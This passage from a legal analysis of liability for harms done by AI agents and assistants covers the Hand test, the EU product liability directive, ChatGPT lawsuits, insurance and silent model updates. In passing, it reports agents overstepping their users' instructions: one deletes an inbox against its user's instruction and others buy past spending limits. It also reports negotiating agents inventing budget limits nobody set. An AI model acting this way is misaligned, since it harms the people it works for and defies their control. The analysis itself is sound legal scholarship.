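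The main difference for the office-supplies case is in the evidence a court would look at. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which an agent had to build a small server while things kept going wrong. The agent changed its methods but never its goal, and they compare this with the persistence that criminal courts treat as a sign of purpose. An agent that has lost a rule can be just as persistent. If the shop rejected one payment card and the agent tried another, it would look determined to buy the chair, and in a sense it would be. But this would not show whether it meant to break a limit that was no longer in its input. Persistence is therefore poor evidence that an agent that has lost an instruction intended harm.

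Treating the conduct as intentional makes more sense in contract law. The customer authorised the agent to buy things, and the shop had no way to know about the limit. Gervais and Nay argue that people who delegate decisions bear the risk of how their agent makes them, so the customer would probably have to honour the order. The customer would then need to recover its $50 from the product maker, and that claim would depend on whether the maker had been careless.

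Gervais and Nay's opacity factor could help with that claim. When a company controls a system but can't reconstruct what it did, they would let courts draw conclusions against the company. This would give product makers a good reason to record the text the model received. The rule could be harsh on a product maker whose developer encrypts the summaries, although it might also lead product makers to insist on summaries they can read.

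Ayres and Balkin's approach seems better overall for this class of harm. Gervais and Nay's approach adds the most when a system devises its own harmful strategy. In another of their experiments, for example, negotiating agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them.

### Was the precaution worth its cost?

An objective standard still needs some way to determine what reasonable care requires. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

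*B* < *P* × *L*

The obvious precaution for the office-supplies company is to put the customer's rule back after every compaction. The calculation below covers 1,000 compactions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reinserted rule | 47 tokens | Chen's experiment |
| Later calls that carry it | 20 per compaction | Assumption |
| Price of input text | $3 per million tokens | Assumption |
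| Compactions followed by a forbidden request | 1% | Assumption |
| Forbidden requests that the agent carries out | 30% | Chen's experiment, with very short summaries |
| Loss each time | $50 | Assumption |

The burden is 1,000 × 47 × 20 = 940,000 tokens, or about $2.82. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × $50 = $150. The precaution prevents about 53 times as much loss as it costs, so on these figures the company was negligent to leave it out.

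Changing the violation rate doesn't alter this conclusion. In one of Chen's tests, agents with longer summaries broke rules only 7% of the time, which would reduce the expected loss to $35. The share of compactions that lead to a forbidden request matters more. If it were only one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1.50 and the precaution would not be worth its price. The break-even point is about one in 5,300. Outsiders can only guess at the actual share, but a product maker could estimate it from its own logs.

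The calculation also assumes that reinserting the rule always works, as it did for Chen. If violations fell only to 13%, the rate Wang and colleagues found after restating the inbox instruction, the precaution would save $85, still far more than $2.82.

The biggest omission is the cost of building the feature. Using a model to pick out the rules would also add to the running cost. If the feature cost $20,000 to build, an invented figure, the company would recover that after about 136,000 compactions, or more than 600,000 at the 7% violation rate. A large product would probably reach either number quickly, while a small start-up might never do so. Under the Hand test, a large company can therefore be negligent and a small one careful when both made the same decision.

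Larger losses make the start-up's position harder to defend. If a serious bleed counts as a loss of $100,000, keeping a 47-token note about warfarin is worth its running cost even if it prevents only one bleed in 35 million compactions. Engineering would again cost extra, but most of that money would pay for a feature that also protected every other instruction.

Hindsight can make all these figures misleading, because people who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. A jury in the office-supplies case would hear about one lost rule and one cheap remedy, but the manager had to consider every way the product could go wrong. If he had a list of 200 possible safeguards at $20,000 each, building them all would have cost $4 million. A fair assessment uses the probabilities he could have estimated when he chose the short summaries, and compares that remedy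 with the other safeguards on his list. It should also count what he could have learned from a modest test, such as giving the agent a spending limit, running it until compaction and asking it to buy a chair.

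## The view that the product maker should pay, whatever its fault

Under the Hand test, if the maker of the household assistant took every precaution that was worth its cost and the woman on warfarin still had a serious bleed, a court would find no negligence and she would bear the loss herself. Under strict liability, the maker would have to compensate her if she showed that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. She would not have to show that anyone had been careless.

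Courts and legislatures developed this rule mainly for manufactured goods. The European Union is extending it to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, and families in the United States are relying on it in lawsuits over deaths.

### Who can best carry the loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that the household assistant has 10 million users and that lost medical facts lead to 50 serious bleeds a year, each costing the victim $100,000. A safeguard that preserves such facts would cost $1 million a year and prevent 40 of the bleeds, saving $4 million. A careful maker would add it, but ten bleeds a year would remain, costing $1 million in total. Under a negligence rule, the ten victims would bear that loss. Under strict liability, the maker would pay for it and could recover the money by charging each user 10 cents more per year.

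In this example, strict liability spreads a loss that could ruin ten people across ten million people who would barely notice it, but it doesn't make the product any safer than a perfectly enforced negligence rule would. The maker can spread the loss because it sets the price and can insure the whole product, whereas a user is unlikely to insure herself against a truncation rule she has never heard of.

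In practice, negligence rules are far from perfectly enforced, because victims have to prove carelessness and most of the evidence is in the maker's own code and logs. If fewer than one victim in five could prove it, a maker without the safeguard would pay less than $1 million a year in damages, so leaving it out would be cheaper. Lawmakers acknowledged victims' disadvantage in obtaining evidence in the recitals, or explanatory notes, to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and called liability without fault the "sole means" of apportioning the risks of modern technology fairly.

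Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but people still have to realise that the product hurt them. A woman who never connects her bleed with a chat about dinner won't sue under any rule. With the same figures, the maker would save money by leaving out the safeguard if fewer than one in four victims made a claim.

Strict liability also avoids much of the dispute over responsibility gaps, since a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. Some victims will find this unsatisfying, because they want someone to admit a mistake.

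### What the rule could cost

A maker that pays for the harm its product does can't usually charge for all the good it does. The household assistant might warn 500 people a year about dangerous combinations of drugs and give ten people bad advice. Its maker would owe compensation to the ten and receive nothing extra for the 500, so it might make the assistant refuse all questions about medicines, which would be worse for users as a group. The danger is greatest for small companies and makers of free products, which can't easily spread a large award over their customers.

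German institutions raised related worries about their country's version of the new European law. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. The DIHK, the national chamber of industry and commerce, called in its *Stellungnahme* (2026) for fair procedure in the rules on disclosing evidence.

Another objection is that "defective" is a vague word for a chatbot. A kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is plainly defective, but nobody can expect an assistant to remember every sentence of a months-long conversation. A court therefore has to decide how much forgetting makes the assistant defective. It will probably consider what a better design would have cost, which is much of what it would do in a negligence case.

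Some harms also depend heavily on the user. Advice to take ibuprofen is fine for most adults but unsafe for some, and the same change to a companion app can leave one user indifferent and another desperate. A maker can't adjust its price for vulnerabilities it doesn't know about. Supporters can answer that the maker can still estimate how many vulnerable users it has, as insurers do, and that courts can reduce compensation when the victim was partly at fault. Reducing compensation is reasonable when a user ignored a clear instruction, but it would be harsh when the user was in a mental health crisis.

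These objections are weakest when a harness drops an instruction. The user has already supplied the necessary fact, the maker controls what happens to it, and keeping it rarely makes the product less useful. The objections are stronger against liability for advice and companionship, where the feature that hurts some people often helps others.

### A claim under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose the household assistant goes on sale in Germany in January 2027, and the woman on warfarin lives there.

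She can sue over the assistant because software now counts as a product, whether it runs on her phone or in the cloud, but information does not. The recitals give media files and e-books as examples of content outside the law, so the maker could argue that bad medical advice is only information. She could reply that her complaint is about what the software did, not about a published text. It removed her message and then produced advice for a different patient, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her reading seems the better one when software drops text, but a court could find it harder to apply when a model received everything and still gave a wrong answer.

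A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has someone else make it and sells it under their own name. The product maker therefore can't avoid liability by pointing out that it bought the model from a developer. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a component, if the model was defective and made the whole product defective. She could then claim the full amount from either company, and they would divide it between themselves. But a component maker isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would therefore probably avoid liability if the product maker wrote the truncation rule, but probably not if the developer supplied the summarising service that left out the warfarin.

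The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, with some exceptions. The woman's bleed is a personal injury, so she could recover her medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

She must also show a defect, which means that the product lacked "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. She has a good argument, because the whole conversation was on her screen and nothing suggested that the assistant had lost part of it. A sentence in the terms of service about shortened conversations wouldn't protect the maker, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe and no contract can exclude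 this liability towards her.

#### Defects that arrive in an update

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from software, including an update, that remains within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer didn't supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates, so the maker of a cloud product keeps control for as long as the product runs. If the January version of the assistant kept the warfarin and a version swap in June made it lose the drug, the maker would still be liable.

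Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the maker still controls the product after launch, that knowledge includes what people have learned since. A maker in 2027 would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have known that summaries lose instructions.

Products already on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. An update can move such a product to the new law if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another test, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a danger, increase one or change the nature of one. Replacing the model behind an old assistant might qualify, but a small change to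 the assistant's instructions usually wouldn't. An injured user may therefore need to know which version answered her and what had changed, information she won't have if the assistant was updated without notice.

#### Evidence from inside the system

The woman has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the text the model received. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

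If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The European Union specifically mentions claims that would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can contest each presumption.

The maker has to disclose only evidence it has, so a maker that never stored the model's input has none to disclose. The recitals close this gap only where another law requires logs. Without logs, she could retype the conversation and show that the assistant loses the first message, provided that nobody has changed the truncation rule since.

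### An inbox, a companion and a bank account

The directive gives quite different results for three other losses.

| Loss | How the directive treats it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a private inbox | Destroyed data, unless someone uses the data for work | Covered, often for a small sum |
| A user grieves for a retired companion | Only medically recognised psychological damage counts | Usually not covered |
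| An agent spends or loses money | Pure economic loss | Not covered |

An agent that deletes private emails after its user told it to wait has obviously malfunctioned, so the user could probably rely on a presumption of defect. How much compensation she could claim is less certain. If she can restore the emails from a backup at no cost, she has suffered no material loss. If she pays a specialist to recover them, the maker owes her that money. If they are permanently lost and included letters from her late father, she can claim for the sentimental loss only where national law allows it.

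Work email makes her position worse. The directive covers property used partly for work, such as a family laptop, but not data used partly for work. A court would have to decide whether a few messages from an employer exclude the whole inbox or only those messages.

Summer Yue's agent ran on OpenClaw, which is open-source. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A European user with the same loss might therefore have no claim over OpenClaw, unless a company had built it into a commercial product. The user could still sue a developer that sold them access to the model, but would need to show that the model itself was defective.

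A claim for grief over a companion usually fails at the first step, because sadness is not an injury under the directive. Depression diagnosed by a doctor can be, if it affects the person's general health and could require treatment. The user would still need to show that the withdrawal or update made the product unsafe, which is harder than showing that it made her unhappy. A companion suddenly rejecting users its maker knows are isolated looks more like a safety defect than one being withdrawn after several months' notice.

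The Replika case also raises an unusual defence, since a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. Even if the new law had applied in 2023, the Italian order would probably have excused only part of what the company did, because the company changed the app for users everywhere, not just in Italy.

The European Union's directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. If the office-supplies agent buys a forbidden chair, its customer can't use the directive to recover the $50. A company couldn't claim in any case, because only natural persons can. A private user whose agent sends her savings to the wrong account couldn't recover them under the directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give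 an agent their bank credentials will bear the resulting losses. These users would have to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

The exclusion keeps the number of claims manageable, but it fits AI agents badly. Many of them are built to buy, book and pay, so a lost instruction will often cost money without hurting anyone or destroying a file.

### National laws and the withdrawn proposal

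A directive normally becomes enforceable against companies only when a country writes it into national law, and many countries were late in doing so. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, as finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

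Germany has since passed its law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the Bundestag vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules apply from 9 December. Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, so someone injured there may have to rely on the older national law for a while.

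National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally does. Reed Smith also found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts might let claimants use the presumptions more easily than the directive intends, which could lead to litigation.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI under national law by giving them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. Because it followed national rules on damage, it could have helped some people whose only loss was financial. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

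On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said people call "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needed less regulation and already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

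Kokalari's reply is weaker on compensation than on safety. The AI Act sets duties for companies and allows regulators to fine them, but a fine doesn't compensate victims. The Act can help victims indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule may create a presumption of defect under the product liability directive. That doesn't help the person whose agent lost her savings. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points to a different gap. Companies can harm outsiders while testing a system they have not yet put on the market.

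### Defective designs in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. A product's design is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous, even if the company built every copy correctly. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California also lets a plaintiff argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If she instead argues that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, and proves that the design caused her injury, the maker has to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

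A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The household assistant could have displayed a warning such as "earlier messages are no longer available to the assistant". The woman would need to persuade the court that, had she seen it, she would have mentioned the warfarin again, which seems likely. Liability for failure to warn is not always fully strict, since it can depend on what the maker knew or should have known.

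The alternative design is easy to describe when a harness drops text, because the maker can keep the user's rules in a separate list. It is harder to describe for a model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative system chooses certain words. If no line of code produced an answer, a plaintiff may struggle to say which part of the design should have been different.

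This difficulty is limited because a plaintiff doesn't have to explain each word if she can show that another version of the whole product was safer. For OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, the obvious alternative was the version it replaced. She would still have to prove that the earlier version would have avoided her injury, and she might need OpenAI's test results to do it.

### What American courts have decided

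The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app, and had sent them messages about suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the strict liability claim, arguing that its software was not a product.

On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The company had also argued that users have a constitutional right to receive its chatbots' speech. National Law Review reports that the judge let the company assert its users' rights but was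 not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

The distinction between design and expression helps people whose instructions were lost to truncation, because a truncation rule is clearly part of the design and expresses nothing. Flattery is a harder case, because the company trained the tendency into the model, but the model harms the user through words.

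#### The ChatGPT cases in California

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition on 3 February to coordinate twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI, which are now the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued after he died by suicide at 16. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order concerns how the courts will manage the cases and contains no finding that ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

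The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or warnings, and that its design encouraged psychological dependence through human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, and a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the central claim is that GPT-4o is a defective product.

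The complaint about memory shows how hard it can be to choose an alternative design. An assistant with no memory would be less able to make users dependent on it but would miss more warning signs. The plaintiffs might do better to propose one that keeps short, dated safety notes.

OpenAI disputes liability. In its filings, the company calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", which matters because strict product liability often doesn't apply to services. In the Raine case, it has denied causing the death and blamed misuse of the product. AI companies may also rely on free speech, or on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply. Section 230 seems a poor fit for text that the company's own model generated, though courts haven't settled this.

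A separate federal case in Florida concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

#### A federal ruling and new state suits

In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause or dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid delusions over several months. OpenAI argued that the case overlapped too much with a state suit over his mother's death. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg doubted whether the state case would settle the federal one. OpenAI may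 have known different things about the risk that a user would harm himself and the risk that he would harm someone else. The ruling lets the suit continue without deciding any of the estate's claims.

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main accusation as that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. The states also allege harm from dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and collection of children's data. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. If the states prove that OpenAI misled the public, they could win penalties or changes to the product without proving that the product was defective or injured a particular person.

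Private plaintiffs sued in the same month. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. The result resembles that of the warfarin case, but nothing in the allegation suggests that the software dropped part of the conversation.

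Plaintiffs can take some encouragement from social media litigation. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge in June 2026 upheld a verdict that Meta and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Courts can therefore hold software companies liable for psychological harm, although a feed of other people's posts differs from a chatbot's own answers.

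As of early December 2026, no reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT is defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### When the maker cannot pay

Strict liability gives an injured person a claim against the maker, but if the maker is bankrupt, as Character.AI announced it was in October 2026, the injured person has to share what is left with other creditors. Suppose a bankrupt company has $30 million left and lenders with priority take $20 million. If 100 injured users are owed $1 million each and other creditors without priority are owed another $100 million, the remaining $10 million pays 5 cents per dollar owed, and each injured user gets $50,000.

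The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. A start-up with $5 million in assets has little more to lose from a $100 million judgment than from a $5 million one. It may choose a cheap, risky design that a larger company would reject.

Families suing Character.AI also sued Google and the app's founders, which gave them other possible sources of payment. Where more than one company is liable, European law lets an injured person collect the whole sum from whichever can pay. But this doesn't help the woman on warfarin if a bankrupt start-up wrote the truncation rule and the model worked properly, because the model's developer would not be liable.

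#### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require makers of higher-risk AI products to carry insurance, as many do with drivers. Victims could then claim from the insurer even if the maker could not pay. Insurers could charge more for an agent that deletes files without approval, or refuse to cover one that keeps no record of the model's input. A start-up would then bear part of the cost of a dangerous design before anyone was hurt.

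Insurance works best when losses are independent, but AI products that share a model may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 products, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than five in one year is less than one in 1,000, so reserves of $50 million would nearly always be enough. If all the products use the same model and fail only when a bad update breaks it, the expected total is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Insurers would have to limit how many products on one model they covered, charge much more, or ask governments to cover the largest losses.

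They would also need claims data that barely exist yet. A premium set too high would keep small makers out of the market, and one set too low would subsidise dangerous products. Agents that can delete data and assistants sold for medical use would be a sensible place to start, because their harms are easiest to recognise.

#### Compensation funds

A fund could help where no solvent maker or insurer exists. A levy of 5 cents a year on each of 500 million users would raise $25 million a year, enough to pay 250 people $100,000 each. The fund could pay everyone who met its medical criteria, without a trial over the product's design. Some European countries already have schemes to compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

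A broad fund would have to decide which harms an AI had caused, which is often the hardest question in a lawsuit too. It would also make careful companies pay for careless ones unless the levy reflected each maker's record. A narrower fund that paid only when a liable company was insolvent would partly avoid the difficulty of deciding causation, since a court would usually have examined the claim already. It would also cost less, and would still compensate victims if a company like Character.AI went bankrupt.

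The directive permits such funds but doesn't require them. The European Union prefers that they not use public money. The directive also doesn't require makers to buy insurance, but the Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available.

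## The view that responsibility follows control and knowledge

Strict liability makes it easier for an injured person to collect from the product maker, but it doesn't cover every loss, and the companies involved still have to share the cost. Another view is that each party should answer for the harm it could have foreseen and prevented, which requires both knowledge and control. In the warfarin case, the woman knew she took the drug, but she couldn't see or change the truncation rule. The product maker didn't know about her prescription, but it wrote the rule and could have foreseen that some users would mention a medicine early in a long conversation. On this view, foreseeing that general risk is enough, because careless people rarely know in advance whom they will hurt, and most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the product maker.

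A company could try to avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, so the principle has to count what it would have learned with reasonable effort as something it knew. It could also give up control. A product maker that buys encrypted summaries from a developer can't inspect them, but it should be responsible for choosing that service if it could have used one with readable summaries.

Like a negligence rule, this principle leaves the loss with the victim if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Lawmakers can combine it with strict liability by having one company pay the victim first and then dividing the cost according to each party's control and knowledge.

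### Who controls what

*Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper on AI and the law of agency, describes how several parties shape what an AI agent does. A trainer sets the model's parameters, a host sets system instructions, another company adds its own prompts and tools, and the user types a request. The table below sorts four decisions by role (developer, product maker, deployer and user). One company may have several of these roles.

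| Decision | Developer | Product maker | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stays in context | Sets the size of the context window and may supply the summaries | Usually writes the rule for cutting or summarising | Can test long sessions and add standing instructions | Can repeat a fact, but usually can't see what the software dropped |
| What the system remembers | Trains the model that writes and reads the notes | Designs the memory and its controls | Can often switch memory off | Can correct or delete notes, if the product allows it |
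| When the version changes | Releases, changes and retires models | Picks a version within the developer's limits | Can delay a change only if the product offers a choice | Can usually only accept it or leave |
| What the system may do without approval | Trains the model's caution | Builds the approval step and any hard limits | Sets permissions for its own setting | Grants access, and approves or refuses when asked |

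Parties further from the developer mostly have less control over the software but know more about the particular situation. At the swimming pool, for example, the caretaker knew about the open drain and the developer didn't. Responsibility therefore depends heavily on what the parties tell each other. A developer that knows its software's summaries leave out rules should warn product makers, and a caretaker who knows about an open drain should tell the agent, as this one did.

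*Agents Aren't Agents* reaches the harsher conclusion that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the AI service, which would take full responsibility for what the AI does. The paper argues that software can't be a legal agent because it can't make agreements or own anything, and can't be wholly loyal to a user when a company's instructions override the user's. This is attractive as a rule about whom the user can sue. It seems too blunt as a rule about who finally bears the loss, because the service provider would pay even when a developer changed the model without notice or a deployer switched off a safeguard.

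### What companies downstream can find out

A deployer can fairly be held responsible for a version change only if it can tell that the change has happened. *Silent Updates* (August 2026) measured how much nine developers disclose about changes to the models they serve. Its scorecard has 29 questions for developers, worth up to 37 points in total. The average score was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

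Many of the questions concern the difference between a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, and an alias, which is a name the developer can point at a new snapshot. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

| What the developer provides | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers in its model names | 9 of 9 |
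| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can stay on | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

GPT-5 illustrates the last two rows. OpenAI published a safety document that describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers use dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. A hospital that chose the model because of its safety scores couldn't check whether it was using the version that was tested.

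People who use a chatbot on a website learn even less. None of the seven developers with such a chatbot disclosed which snapshot it used. Eight of the nine developers keep a public list of changes, but they record new models and prices more reliably than changes in an existing model's behavior.

The study also covered seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models on their own computers and sell access to them. Hosts were scored on a separate set of four criteria; six scored 3 and Fireworks AI scored 2. A host can change how a model behaves without changing its name. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. A host may also store the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, which can alter its answers, and only Together AI disclosed this for each model. Amazon kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic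 retired it from its own service, so a deployer who followed only Anthropic's announcements could have had the wrong retirement date.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, another host, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later check that nothing has changed. Independent testing could make up for some of the missing information, but six of the nine developers' terms forbid benchmarking or restrict competitors in ways that might discourage such testing.

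One person did all the scoring. The co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the developers again, so a second rater might well have produced different totals. The paper also gives the number of developers that document behaviour changes as both three and four in one place. It relies on public documents and ordinary programmers' access, so a large customer with a private contract may know more. A low score shows poor public disclosure, not misconduct. The finding that no outsider can match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable than the average score, because the team searched for counterexamples and a single one would have disproved it.

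Given these results, it is unfair to blame a deployer for failing to notice a particular unannounced change. It is still fair to blame one that has no plan for such changes, since developers state that an alias can move to a newer model.

*Silent Updates* proposes that developers log and disclose changes to the parts around a model, including instructions, filters, routing and tool access. The list doesn't include the rules for truncation and compaction. Regulators who adopted the proposal would need to add them, or a company could start dropping users' earliest messages without having to tell anyone.

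### What a deployer can test

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a way for deployers to take back some control. Their April paper treats a model like any other software component that a company should test before accepting a new version:

1. The deployer writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for how the model must behave in its product. Despite the name, they are not agreements with the developer.
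2. It builds regression tests, which check that things that worked before still work, and groups them by the kind of harm a failure would cause.
3. It runs each test several times on the new version and scores each group separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.
4. A gate blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. The deployer then changes its instructions, switches to a fallback or keeps the old version.

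In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. A pharmacy chain that offered the household assistant to its customers could use the same method. Its contract might forbid the assistant to recommend ibuprofen to anyone who had mentioned a blood thinner at any earlier point in the conversation. In the test, a user would mention warfarin, discuss recipes for twenty exchanges and then ask about a sore back.

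A few test runs can easily miss dangerous advice. If an update gives such advice in 10% of such conversations, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five runs will all look safe. If it does so in 1% of conversations, the pharmacy needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A large chain can do this for its most dangerous cases, but a single pharmacist who puts an assistant on a website probably can't.

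Chishti and colleagues tested their method by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts and running each three to five times. Login code stayed stable across models, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke. This difference supports scoring each kind of risk separately. The trial was small, though, and the team chose its thresholds by intuition.

Testing can keep a harmful update from reaching customers only while the deployer can stay on the old version. If the developer changes the model behind a fixed name, customers are already using the new one when the tests run, so the tests can only alert the deployer to a problem. A pharmacy that tests every Monday could expose its customers to a dangerous change for a week before noticing it, and it would still need a second model to switch to.

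It can also be hard to tell whether anything has changed. In the trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change but acknowledge that ordinary randomness can look the same from outside. A fault may also affect only some requests. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of bugs in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. At that rate, five test requests would all have missed the fault 42% of the time, assuming each request had an independent chance of being affected.

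The deployer's responsibility should depend on the choice it had. A company that ignores an announced update, or skips tests it had the means to run, is at fault. If the developer changed a supposedly fixed version without warning, the developer bears most of the responsibility.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act writes a similar division into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes rules that depend on the level of risk. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who can get a loan, and robot-assisted surgery. The Act calls both developers and product makers "providers", but gives them different duties.

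| Role in the Act | Usual party | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Product maker | Manage risks, build in automatic logs and human oversight, write instructions for use, and monitor the system after sale |
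| Deployer of a high-risk system | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Someone who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the woman on warfarin would have none of these duties.

A buyer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruitment agency that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it made the decision that created the risk. The original provider must cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

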